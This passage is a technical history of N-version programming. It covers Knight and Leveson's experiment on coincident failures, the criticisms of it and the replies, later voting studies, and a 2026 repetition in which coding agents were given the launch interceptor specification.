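With the published failure counts, P₀ is 0.981165, P₁ is 0.018708 and Pmore is 0.000127. Over n = 1,000,000 inputs, independence thus predicts about 127 coincident failures. The number K of such inputs would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(nPmore(1 − Pmore)), or about 11. The test statistic expresses the gap between observation and prediction in standard deviations:

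z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore)).

Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51 for K = 1,255, which corresponds to a prediction of 126; the small difference from 127 does not affect the result. They had set the rejection threshold at z = 2.33, which chance alone would exceed 1% of the time. About 153 coincident failures would have reached it. The actual count was about ten times the prediction, so they rejected the model. Independence was the only assumption they considered open to doubt.

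The same data allow a finer comparison, because Knight and Leveson also published how many programs failed each time.

| Programs failing on the same input | Observed inputs | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| Exactly one | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| Exactly two | 551 | 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | 0.45 |

The excess is far larger for three or more programs than for two. Independence predicts that three programs would fail together about once in two million inputs, but it happened 704 times in one million. This weakens the case for adding versions to make up for shared failures, because a majority vote of five fails when three are wrong.

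The error correlation ρ, by contrast, can be close to zero even when rare failures coincide many times more often than independence predicts. Averaged over all pairs of the 27 programs, ρ is about 0.018, which by the formula in the previous section would make three versions equivalent to 2.9 independent votes. But when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input with a probability of 1.8%, compared with its usual 0.07%.

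### Two faults that several programmers shared

The programs contained 45 faults, with up to seven in a single program. The number of faults was a poor guide to reliability. The program with seven faults failed 883 times, while one with three failed 9,656 times. Many faults were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's return value on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused failures on only 1,297 of a million inputs.

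However, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these faults tended to be more obscure. Knight and Leveson describe two of them.

Some launch conditions require the program to compare angles, such as checking whether an angle falls short of 180 degrees by more than a given margin. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because the cosine always falls as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees. Near either end of that range, though, the cosine hardly changes. Angles of 179.95 and 180 degrees are 3.14072 and 3.14159 radians, so they differ at six significant digits. Their cosines are −0.9999996 and −1, which round to the same six-digit value. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. A shared misconception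 therefore does not always lead to many coincident failures.

The second fault concerns whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The three points are in line if the angle is zero, which puts the other two on the same side of the first, or 180 degrees, which puts them on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the programs used the check in different ways, but the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed.

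Programs also failed together because of mistakes that had nothing obvious in common. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and found that different logical errors, sometimes in different parts of the solution, caused correlated failures. They concluded that some special-case inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once. Knight mapped regions of inputs that cause failure by moving two coordinates of the radar points in small steps while holding the others fixed. For the faults shown, the program gave a wrong answer at every point inside the region. One region was large enough to map in steps of 0.2, while another needed steps of a millionth.

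Knight and Leveson considered three explanations for the shared faults. First, some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which is the idea behind the difficulty function θ(x). Second, programmers may make unique and shared mistakes equally often, but compilers and tests catch more of the unique ones. Third, the specification may have misled everyone. They thought the third unlikely because the specification had already been used in one experiment and because, in their opinion, none of the shared faults involved an ambiguity or an omission in it. Forgetting the 180-degree case, for example, is a mistake in geometry, and trusting cosines is one in numerical analysis. The students' questionnaires also supported the first explanation, because their answers about which parts had given them the most trouble were surprisingly similar.

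The specification may, however, have contributed to the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Ron and colleagues gave the same document to coding agents in 2026 and traced many of the agents' shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages.

Bishop points to another possible cause, the error masking described in the previous section. Most of the launch conditions are met if at least one group of points has some property, so a mistake about one group can change the result only on inputs where no other group satisfies the condition. Bishop estimates that masking in this problem could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, and calls the launch interceptor "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. If so, masking alone could account for an excess as large as the one observed. The failures would still be dependent, but a program with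 fewer conditions that can be met in more than one way might show a smaller excess.

### The objections and the replies

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and from three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. After almost five years, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their statements one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The tone on both sides was sharp. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and Knight and Leveson called one criticism "truly outrageous".

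Avizienis objected that the experiment had not used N-version programming, which he described as a rigorous method with strict rules of isolation and a protocol for communication. He said Knight and Leveson had documented neither, and had therefore measured only their own improvised way of writing several programs. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the definition Avizienis had published and the method of the earlier UCLA experiments. Their paper described the rules on communication, which they considered identical to those in UCLA's latest study, and 3,000 miles separated some of the programmers. The evidence on isolation favors them, since contact between students could hardly explain failures shared by programs from both universities.

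Critics objected that the programmers were students. UCLA's most recent study, which produced flight control software, had also used students, but it paid them a full-time salary for twelve weeks in the summer and had them work in pairs. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs alone as a class project during term. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay or two extra weeks would make people less likely to make the same errors. They conceded that professionals might behave differently, but said that professionals' errors might coincide more often, because students might make more haphazard mistakes. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. This is a single case, and neither side had run the experiment with professionals.

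**Critics argued that the programs were poorly tested.** Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 random inputs completely unacceptable for life-critical systems, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested the programs themselves and that the 200 inputs were only an entry check for the experiment, kept short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. They agreed that the procedure was inadequate for life-critical software.

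The arithmetic supports Joseph's claim that the check was weak. A program that fails on 0.07% of inputs, the average in the experiment, passes 200 random tests 87% of the time, and one as unreliable as the worst of the 27 passes 14% of the time. For the argument about independence, though, more testing would also have to remove shared faults at least as readily as the others. Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's 1988 study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

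Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson defined failure too strictly, because they counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. In that case, a voter would find no majority and would not return a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it returns nothing when it should return something, since otherwise one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it always stop. Which view is right depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on.

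A related objection was that Knight and Leveson compared all 241 values as a block, so two programs that were wrong about different values counted as failing together. A student at Virginia repeated the votes value by value and got identical results. Avizienis and Lyu had made the opposite complaint, that the comparison used only the single launch decision, but they had misread the paper.

Avizienis and Lyu objected that the problem was too small to allow diversity. They contrasted the six-page specification, which one student had satisfied in 327 lines of code, with the 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines of the UCLA flight control study. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, since even a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. They argued that the UCLA specification was longer because it told programmers how to do the work, down to the exact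 algorithms for basic operations. It also fixed the intermediate values that programs had to compute, so that the system could compare them. The UCLA researchers acknowledged in their own report that these features had limited diversity. Knight and Leveson argued that a short specification that stated only what the program must do left more room for differences, and in their opinion their 27 programs differed widely in structure and algorithms.

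Avizienis and Lyu described the results of UCLA's flight control study as different from Knight and Leveson's. This was the most important objection, because it could have shown that a better process restores independence. The six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, again with one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all unrelated.

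Knight and Leveson replied that these were counts of faults, whereas independence is a property of failures. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as had happened with their own programs, so a low number of identical faults does not establish independence. They compared the published data from five experiments: their own, the flight control study, Chen's and Kelly's earlier experiments at UCLA, and one that NASA organized with four universities.

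| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate per version | Did failures prove independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | No |
| Chen | 7 | 32 | Not reported | Not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 27% | Not tested |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | No |
| UCLA flight control | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not tested |

None of the UCLA experiments had tested independence, and they probably could not have. At the rate Knight and Leveson observed, a thousand inputs would produce about one coincident failure among 27 programs, and fewer among six. The table also provides some evidence against the charge that Knight and Leveson's programs were of poor quality. Their programs failed much less often than Kelly's, although they admit that Kelly may have chosen especially difficult inputs.

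Avizienis objected that others could not repeat the experiment, and he considered even the word "experiment" misleading for that reason. But the 1986 paper includes the complete specification as an appendix, and Knight and Leveson pointed out that a second group had already reached the same conclusion with different programs. That group's NASA study was published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and the next section covers its results. Knight was a member of the group, and so was Kelly, one of the critics.

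More broadly, Avizienis held that the results of any one exercise reflect the process, specification and programmers of the time, and that extrapolating from them was premature while the method was still developing. This is a fair warning against applying the factor of ten to other projects, but a weaker defense of independence, which is itself a numerical claim. Knight and Leveson found it odd that Avizienis thought it too early to look at numbers but not too early to use the technique in commercial aircraft. They argued that if a different process would reduce correlated failures, somebody should demonstrate it in a controlled experiment on the same application, and nobody had. After studying the faults, Brilliant and colleagues doubted that minor changes in the development environment would help much.

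### What Knight and Leveson did not claim

Part of the dispute was about conclusions that Knight and Leveson had not drawn. They wrote that their result was conditional on the application and "may or may not extend to other programs". One counterexample is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independence, but it cannot show how strongly versions in another project will depend on one another.

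Knight and Leveson also did not claim that N-version programming is useless. Their result meant that a system might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. They suggested that a project might still reach the reliability it needs by using more versions, if its engineers predicted reliability with Eckhardt and Lee's model. In their experiment, groups of three versions failed less often on average than single versions.

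Knight and Leveson's one piece of practical advice, in a manuscript of the paper, was to defer using N-version programming in crucial systems until further evidence was available. The journal text, as they quote it in their reply, limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independent failures. The narrower advice follows from the data, but the broader advice is a judgment about how much caution safety requires.

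In their reply, Knight and Leveson added that N-version programming would not be their first choice for improving reliability and safety. Above all, they did not think anyone should rely on it for "ultra-high reliability". For critical airliner systems, US regulators ask that failures be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion hours of operation. Nobody had demonstrated that N-version programming could guarantee this, and few researchers had checked whether the money for extra versions would do more good if spent on testing or formally verifying a single program.

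## Later experiments and service experience with separately written programs

Separately written programs do not fail independently, but voting over them can still be worthwhile. In every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of in 2001, systems with several versions failed less often on average than single versions, and sometimes far less often. The gain depends on how good the programs are, which inputs they receive and what the system does when they disagree.

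### Voting among the launch interceptor programs

After rejecting the hypothesis that their 27 programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson tested all 2,925 possible groups of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version Design Versus one Good Version* that, on average, a single program failed on 698 inputs per million and a majority vote of three failed on 37, a 19-fold gain. If the programs had failed independently, a vote would have failed on about 1.1 inputs per million, a gain of roughly 650-fold.

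The observed gain follows almost entirely from a figure in the previous section: when one program failed, another failed on the same input 1.8% of the time. A system that fails only if both of two programs fail would therefore fail about 55 times less often than one program. A majority vote of three is easier to defeat, because there are three pairs and a failure of any pair is enough. Its gain is therefore about a third of 55, or 18. (The exact failure rate is three times the rate at which a pair fails together, minus twice the rate at which all three fail.)

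Reliability differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so no vote could have improved on them. A team that builds three versions gets one group from this distribution and cannot easily tell whether it is a good one.

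Ammann and Knight used the same programs to test a way to get variety with less effort. When a program failed, they ran it again on a slightly altered input. The probability that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

### One aircraft instrument, programmed twice

In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center organized a larger experiment at four universities. Twenty teams of two graduate students spent ten weeks writing programs for an aircraft navigation instrument with eight accelerometers mounted on four faces. Each program had to identify the faulty accelerometers and estimate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest. In total, according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers developed and certified the twenty versions. The researchers then ran the programs on more than 900,000 inputs.

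The gain from voting varied with the state of the sensors. The table uses figures from Littlewood and colleagues, averaged over all single programs and all groups of three.

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | Single program fails, per million | Majority of three fails, per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
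| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

If all six situations were equally common, voting would reduce failures 13-fold. If sensors rarely failed, the gain would be closer to the 4.3 in the first row. Bishop also gives an average gain of only 4 for this experiment, and the gain again varied widely between groups. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the groups masked every failure, while about 10% reduced failures by a fifth or less.

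Bishop attributes the low average mainly to nearly identical faults in several programs. Some programmers had misunderstood the problem, and others had misunderstood the specification, which was so unclear that teams asked an average of 150 questions each. But two quite different faults also caused many coincident failures. Both were in the code that identifies broken sensors, and both tended to show up just as a sensor's status changed.

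Seventeen years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk repeated the exercise with 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*). Lyu had been a critic of Knight and Leveson's experiment. The teams had a corrected specification and wrote in C instead of Pascal. Their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests before a final trial on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed in that trial, and the other four each failed on between 2 and 2,760 inputs.

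Only two pairs of programs failed together, on 57 inputs in total. Both pairs included the same poor program, whose authors had hard-coded an intermediate result to pass a particular test.

Cai and colleagues conclude that a three-version system improves on a single program by a factor of 900 to 20,000. That range is too high for a majority vote. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, which counts each coincidence against only one group. But each pair of programs belongs to 32 groups, and when both programs fail, the vote fails in all 32. The correct average is 57 × 32 / 5,984, or 0.30 failures per group in 100,000 runs. A single program failed 139 times on average, so majority voting reduced failures by a factor of about 460.

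This is still by far the largest gain in any of these experiments, and it is close to what would be expected if the programs failed independently. Multiplying the failure rates of the four faulty programs pair by pair gives 63 expected coincident failures, and 57 were observed. The match is partly luck. One pair failed together 25 times, compared with an expected 8. Another pair never failed together, compared with an expected 17, because one program failed almost entirely in situations that the other always handled correctly.

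Knight and Leveson had challenged their critics to show that a better process reduces correlated failures on the same application. The Hong Kong experiment comes closest to doing so. But the specification, programming language, team size and students' training had all changed since the NASA experiment, and four faulty programs are too few to show which change mattered.

The comparison with the NASA experiment also relies on a questionable failure rate. Cai and colleagues calculate that voting improved the NASA programs by a factor of 80 to 330, starting from a failure rate of 6.9% for a single program. Knight and Leveson put that rate at 0.6%, and none of the six rates in the table above exceeds 2.9%. Starting from 0.6%, the same calculation would give a factor of about 7 to 29, which fits the other analyses better.

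Some mistakes recurred despite the 17 years between the experiments. Each program had to reduce its sensor readings to 12 bits, and 11 of the NASA teams and four of the Hong Kong teams did not do this. The most widespread fault in Hong Kong was in the module that controls the display, one of the simplest parts of the job, and it affected 13 of the 34 programs before acceptance. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers paid less attention to this module because it was simple. An input that nobody considers difficult can therefore make many programs fail.

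A flight control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell fell between these two results. After the first acceptance test, according to Bishop, a majority vote of three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version, or 58 times less often counting the voter's ability to correct a version's errors. Bishop credits the improvement over the NASA experiment to better programs with fewer shared faults.

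### Thousands of programs from a programming contest

Each of these experiments covered one problem and at most a few dozen programs. Van der Meulen got far more data from the Online Judge, a website where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems. For most problems, van der Meulen ran the submitted programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs, compared their outputs with those of a correct program, and calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail together. The thesis reports the gains from pairing programs for sixty problems. It covers only pairs, and a pair fails if both programs fail.

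Unreliable programs failed almost independently, while pairs of reliable programs failed, on average, about 100 times less often than a single program. These results are compatible because independence predicts a larger gain for more reliable programs. If two programs each fail on 10% of inputs, independence predicts only a tenfold gain. If each fails once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts that the pair will fail once in ten billion runs, but a hundredfold gain reduces failures only to once in ten million.

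The average reduction in failures for pairs of reliable contest programs, a factor of 100, is not far from the factor of 55 for pairs of launch interceptor programs, although the problems and programmers had little in common. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote of three gained a third as much as a pair. If the same ratio holds for reliable contest programs, voting would reduce their failures by a factor of about 30.

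Pairing programs written in different languages reduced joint failures further, but only slightly when the languages were C, C++ and Pascal. This weakly supports Littlewood and Miller's idea of forcing teams to use different methods. Building checks into a program to catch errors as it runs helped less than adding a second version, and much less consistently, because a check is useful only if it happens to match the programmer's mistake.

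The contest is a poor model of industrial development. The programs are small, and the programmers were about 22 years old on average. They work unsupervised and can correct and resubmit a program the website rejects as many times as they like. The study is valuable because its main result holds across many problems and does not depend on the quirks of one specification.

### Several versions or one good one

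A project could spend the money for several versions on a single program instead. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

Hatton compared the gain from voting over three programs of ordinary quality with the gain from using the best available methods to write one program. If voting reduces failures 19-fold and the best methods reduce them by less, the three ordinary programs are more reliable. Hatton also held that this advantage increases as the required reliability rises. This assumes that the gain from voting grows as programs improve, even if it grows more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently.

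Littlewood and colleagues tested the assumption on the launch interceptor data. They removed the worst programs to simulate a better development process and the best programs to simulate a worse one, recalculating the gain each time.

| Programs removed | Single program fails, per million | Majority of three fails, per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| Worst 1 | 354 | 32 | 11 |
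| Worst 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| Worst 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Worst 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |
| Best 6 | 902 | 60 | 15 |
| Best 18 | 1,955 | 243 | 8 |

Over the whole range, the gain is larger for better programs, as Hatton assumed, but it does not rise steadily. Removing the worst program halves the average failure rate but hardly affects the vote, since the other two programs had usually outvoted it. The gain therefore drops from 19 to 11, so including one bad program can make voting look more effective. The gain of 92 near the other end of the range is based on only four inputs, out of a million, on which two of the remaining twelve programs failed together.

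The NASA experiment showed the opposite trend. The gain was only 2 to 5 in the three situations where single programs failed least, and 12 and 64 in the two where they failed most. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. The NASA evidence is especially indirect because the same twenty programs produced all six rows of that table, so it shows the effect of harder inputs, whereas Hatton's claim was about better programming.

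Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why both trends are possible. In the running example from the theory section, programs fail with probability 0.01 on the easy 90% of inputs and 0.6 on the hard 10%, and a single program fails 1.9 times as often as a pair. If better methods halve both probabilities, that ratio doubles to 3.8. If they eliminate failures on the easy inputs but do nothing for the hard ones, it falls to 1.7. Whether Hatton is right therefore depends on which failures the extra effort removes. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a project would have to measure the dependence between its versions and predict how it will change, which they consider even harder.

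Bishop separately argues that better programs increase the benefit of voting. Suppose that each version has a probability q of containing no faults. The probability that at least two of three versions are fault-free, and so can outvote any error by the third, is 3q² − 2q³, as for triplicated hardware. If q is 90%, the risk of lacking a fault-free majority is about 3 times lower than the risk that a single program is faulty, and at 99% it is about 30 times lower. The calculation holds even if some inputs are more difficult than others, because whether a program is free of faults doesn't depend on the input. The calculation does assume that nothing else, such as a mistake in the specification, affects all the versions at once.

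The effort of writing extra versions is hard to compare with the effort of improving one. Each version needs its own coding and testing, but the teams can share a specification. In PODS, a European project on reactor protection, one version took nearly 1,000 hours and three took nearly 2,300. Extra versions also reduce the work of testing, because testers can find faults by running the versions on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement, without working out the correct outputs. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults when researchers repeated PODS. It found 18 of 27 in the launch interceptor programs, the same number as more laborious methods.

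Testing a single program has diminishing returns. Littlewood and colleagues cite data from large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one such fault takes a great deal of testing and barely improves the program. This favors adding a second version, at least once the first has been thoroughly tested. In one experiment with professional programmers, adding a second version in a recovery block prevented about 70% of the failures the first would have caused. The second version did not need all the functions of the first, which kept its cost down.

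In 2001, Lui Sha assumed a fixed budget and limited development time and reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton's. According to Pike's *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha found that it is almost always better to spend the whole budget on one reliable program than to divide it among three. Pike argues that N-version programming does improve reliability, but not enough to justify the cost when other forms of fault tolerance are available. No experiment has settled the matter by giving a single team and a group of three teams equal total budgets for the same task.

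### Outputs with few or many possible values

The best voting rule depends partly on how many different outputs the programs can produce. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister compared several rules on the twenty NASA programs. They used the programs as they were before acceptance testing so that failures would be common enough to study. Failure rates ranged from 0.4% to 63%. Five programs failed at the same rate, 58%, which suggests that they shared a fault.

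Besides majority voting, they tried plurality voting, which they call consensus voting. If the programs are equally reliable, fail independently, and spread their wrong outputs evenly over the r possible values, a plurality vote favors the correct output as long as each program is right more than 1/r of the time.

The third rule, maximum likelihood voting, takes account of each program's past reliability. If a program is right with probability p, its vote has the weight

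w = p(r − 1) / (1 − p).

The voter multiplies the weights of all the programs that gave the same output and returns the output with the largest product. Suppose a program that is right 99% of the time gives one output, and two programs that are each right 80% of the time both give another. With two possible outputs, the first program has a weight of 99 and the other two have a combined weight of 4 × 4 = 16, so the voter returns the first program's output. With ten possible outputs, the weights become 891 and 36 × 36 = 1,296, so the voter returns the other output. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong outputs, because two programs are then less likely to give the same one by chance.

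Maximum likelihood voting assumes that programs fail independently and that their wrong outputs are scattered, but shared faults violate both assumptions. Kim and colleagues estimated the programs' reliability on 500 inputs and tested the voting rules on another 500. Maximum likelihood voting still usually did best, though simpler rules could beat it in some groups. In one group of seven programs, a plurality vote was right on 485 of the 500 test inputs, maximum likelihood voting on 481, the best single program on 470 and a majority vote on 442. When programs differed a lot in quality, majority and plurality votes usually did worse than the best program, especially in small groups.

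A plurality vote is right at least as often as a majority vote, since any output with a majority also has a plurality. But when no output has a majority, a plurality vote may return a wrong output, whereas a majority vote returns nothing. Kim and colleagues counted both outcomes as failures, so their results do not show how often plurality voting returned a wrong output in such cases.

Some tasks have more than one correct output, which can make any of these rules give a wrong result. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same section of track. A signalling program can safely stop either train and let the other pass. If the system votes on each signal separately, it could combine parts of two safe plans into an unsafe one. The programs therefore have to vote on key decisions along the way, and these extra votes limit how different their designs can be.

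### Stopping when two programs disagree

The Airbus A310 slat and flap controls and the Swedish railway signals from the first section go to a safe state when their two programs differ, instead of outvoting errors. If only one program is wrong, the outputs differ and the system stops, however strongly the programs' failures are correlated. The danger is limited to cases where both programs give the same wrong output. Engineers still need to know how often that happens, but the system doesn't have to identify which program is right.

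In Knight and Leveson's tests of all 351 pairs of their programs, this design let through fewer wrong outputs than a vote among three programs, but encountered errors more often than a single program. On average, at least one program in a pair was wrong on 1,384 inputs per million, twice the rate for a single program. In more than 99% of these cases, the outputs differed and the comparison caught the error. In the groups of three, at least two programs were wrong on 37 inputs per million. On 35% of those inputs, or about 13 per million, at least two programs agreed on a wrong output, which the vote would have returned. A pair agreed on a wrong output about a third as often, on about 4 inputs per million, because a group of three contains three pairs that could agree on an error.

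A comparing pair would have returned wrong outputs about a third as often as a vote of three, but it would have stopped about 1,380 times per million inputs, compared with 24 for the vote. In Bishop's calculation with fault-free programs, the risk from a pair is likewise as low as a third of the risk from a group of three. The pair is the better choice only if stopping is safe and the operator can tolerate frequent stops.

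The launch interceptor programs had 241 output values, so two wrong programs often gave different outputs. With a single on/off output, two wrong programs always agree, so comparing their outputs never detects an error when both fail.

In a reactor protection system, the two programs do not need to reach a joint decision. Bishop describes the Canadian CANDU reactors, where two differently designed computer systems control separate shutdown mechanisms. Either can shut down the reactor, so a dangerous failure requires both to miss the same emergency.

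Because an aircraft in flight cannot switch off its controls, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft use several pairs of computers. In each pair, one computer monitors the other, and the pair shuts down if their results differ by more than a set amount. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. Presentation slides by Airbus (2005) show two primary and two secondary flight computers, each with a command unit and a monitoring unit. The primary and secondary computers differ in type to protect against design and manufacturing errors. The slides also state that Airbus built the computers to level A, the most demanding level of the aviation software guidelines, so the dissimilar software was an addition to careful development.

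Boeing used different types of processor in its 777 but decided against separately written software. Littlewood and colleagues explain that keeping the programming teams apart would have limited their communication with the engineers who designed the system. Boeing regarded that communication as an important protection against errors in the requirements, which would have affected every version.

### Operating records and the credit given by standards

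By 2001, several safety-critical systems with diverse software had been in service for years, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no reported catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in any of them. They consider this only weak evidence that diversity works. Such failures are rare in any case. One tentative analysis of US aviation records estimated that avionics software with faults serious enough to prompt a safety directive failed once every 1 million to 100 million hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take billions of failure-free hours. Even that record would not show how the same system would have performed with a single, more thoroughly tested program.

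Disagreements between versions are more common, and some have occurred in service. Some may be cases where diversity prevented an accident. Others may be due to a brief hardware fault, which identical copies would have tolerated just as well, or to a difference between two acceptable outputs. Manufacturers have reported finding some software faults this way, none of them dangerous. An operator who traces every disagreement to its cause can use the records to estimate how often a single version fails, but not how often two versions make the same error. Those shared errors matter most, but the system doesn't log them because the versions agree.

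Diverse software was optional under DO-178B, the 1992 civil aviation guidelines that DO-178C has since replaced. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a company could offer it in place of some standard assurance practices, but had to demonstrate the specific benefits it claimed. Airbus did not rely on diversity to certify the A320, A330 and A340, but treated it as an additional reason for confidence.

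IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, grades techniques by four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. In the edition that van der Meulen quotes from 2008, diverse programming is "recommended" for levels 1 to 3 and "highly recommended" for level 4. According to the standard's description of the technique, if a system has a safe state, the designer can move it to that state unless all versions agree, or let any single version trigger a shutdown. If the system has no safe state, the designer can use majority voting, with a fallback such as taking the middle value when there is no majority. The description gives no figure for the expected reduction in failures, and it warns that the technique does not eliminate the remaining design faults or prevent programmers from misinterpreting the specification.

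## Experiments with programs written by language models

The main practical objection to N-version programming was the cost of writing the extra programs, which language models have made very small. In mid-2026, three groups of researchers published tests showing that programs written by language models do not fail independently. Voting still reduced failures, but in the closest repetition of the 1986 experiment it helped less than it had with the students' programs.

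### The launch interceptor problem given to coding agents

A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. Ron and colleagues used five such tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models. They gave each agent the original launch interceptor specification, word for word, and asked it to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations, each attempted once. Like the students, the agents received 15 worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers to six digits.

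Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. Python programs passed most often (18 of 23) and Pascal programs least often (13 of 23).

The researchers then ran the 48 accepted programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a new reference program. Twenty-seven never failed. The average program failed on 387 inputs, compared with 698 for the students' programs, and the worst failed on 10,469. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 programs failed at least once, but the table that Knight and Leveson published shows 21.)

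Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If failures were independent, the 1986 calculation would predict 115 such inputs. The difference is 29 standard deviations, so Ron and colleagues rejected independence as decisively as Knight and Leveson had.

### Eighteen programs with the same mistake

Nearly all of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. Three of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and most of the faulty programs went wrong on the two that use points spaced apart in the list. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the circumcircle is larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), for example, fit inside a circle of radius 5, but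 their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

The published figures show how many programs shared the mistake. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if sixteen programs had identical failures, which makes 120 pairs, and two others matched each other. The voting results imply that two more programs, including the worst one, also failed wherever the sixteen did. Eighteen programs therefore failed together on 419 inputs, and the separate pair failed together on another ten, which accounts for all 429.

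Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The worst groups all failed exactly 419 times because each contained at least two of the eighteen programs that failed on the same 419 inputs. There were 5,406 such groups. Another 46 groups contained the separate pair and failed ten times. The remaining 11,844 groups, or 68%, never failed, because no other two programs failed on the same input.

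On average, voting in threes reduced failures from 387 to 131 per million. The table divides both averages by where the failures came from.

| Source of failures | Average single program | Average vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The worst program alone (10,050 inputs) | 209 | 0 |
| The 419 inputs shared by eighteen programs | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 21 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

About 82% of the gain comes from outvoting a single bad program. Without that program, voting would reduce the average only from 173 to 123, or by 29% instead of 66%. This protection is useful because a program this unreliable still passes the short acceptance test 12% of the time. But a more thorough test would easily catch such a program, which would remove most of the benefit of voting.

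The same program also makes the failures look less dependent than they were. It failed so often that many of its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance, even if the programs failed independently. Leaving it out lowers the expected number of coincident failures from 115 to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. The observed number is then about fourteen times the expected number rather than four times, a slightly higher ratio than in 1986.

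On the 419 shared inputs, a single program fails 38% of the time and a vote of three 31%. More programs would help, since fewer than half of the population gets these inputs wrong, but progress is slow, and a vote of five would still fail on 27% of them. (A vote of all 48 would never have failed, because 27 of the programs never did.)

The students' programs individually failed nearly twice as often as the agents' programs. Voting in threes still reduced the students' failures 19-fold, compared with threefold for the agents, because no single mistake was as common among the students' programs as the most common one was among the agents'. The two experiments generated their random inputs differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

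Changing the programming language did little to prevent the agents' shared mistake. The sixteen programs with identical failures include four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 63% of same-language pairs and 55% of different-language pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The figures are 65% for pairs from the same agent software and 55% for pairs from different agent software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a reanalysis of the data, gives slightly different counts of coincident failures within each language but also reports no significant difference between the languages.

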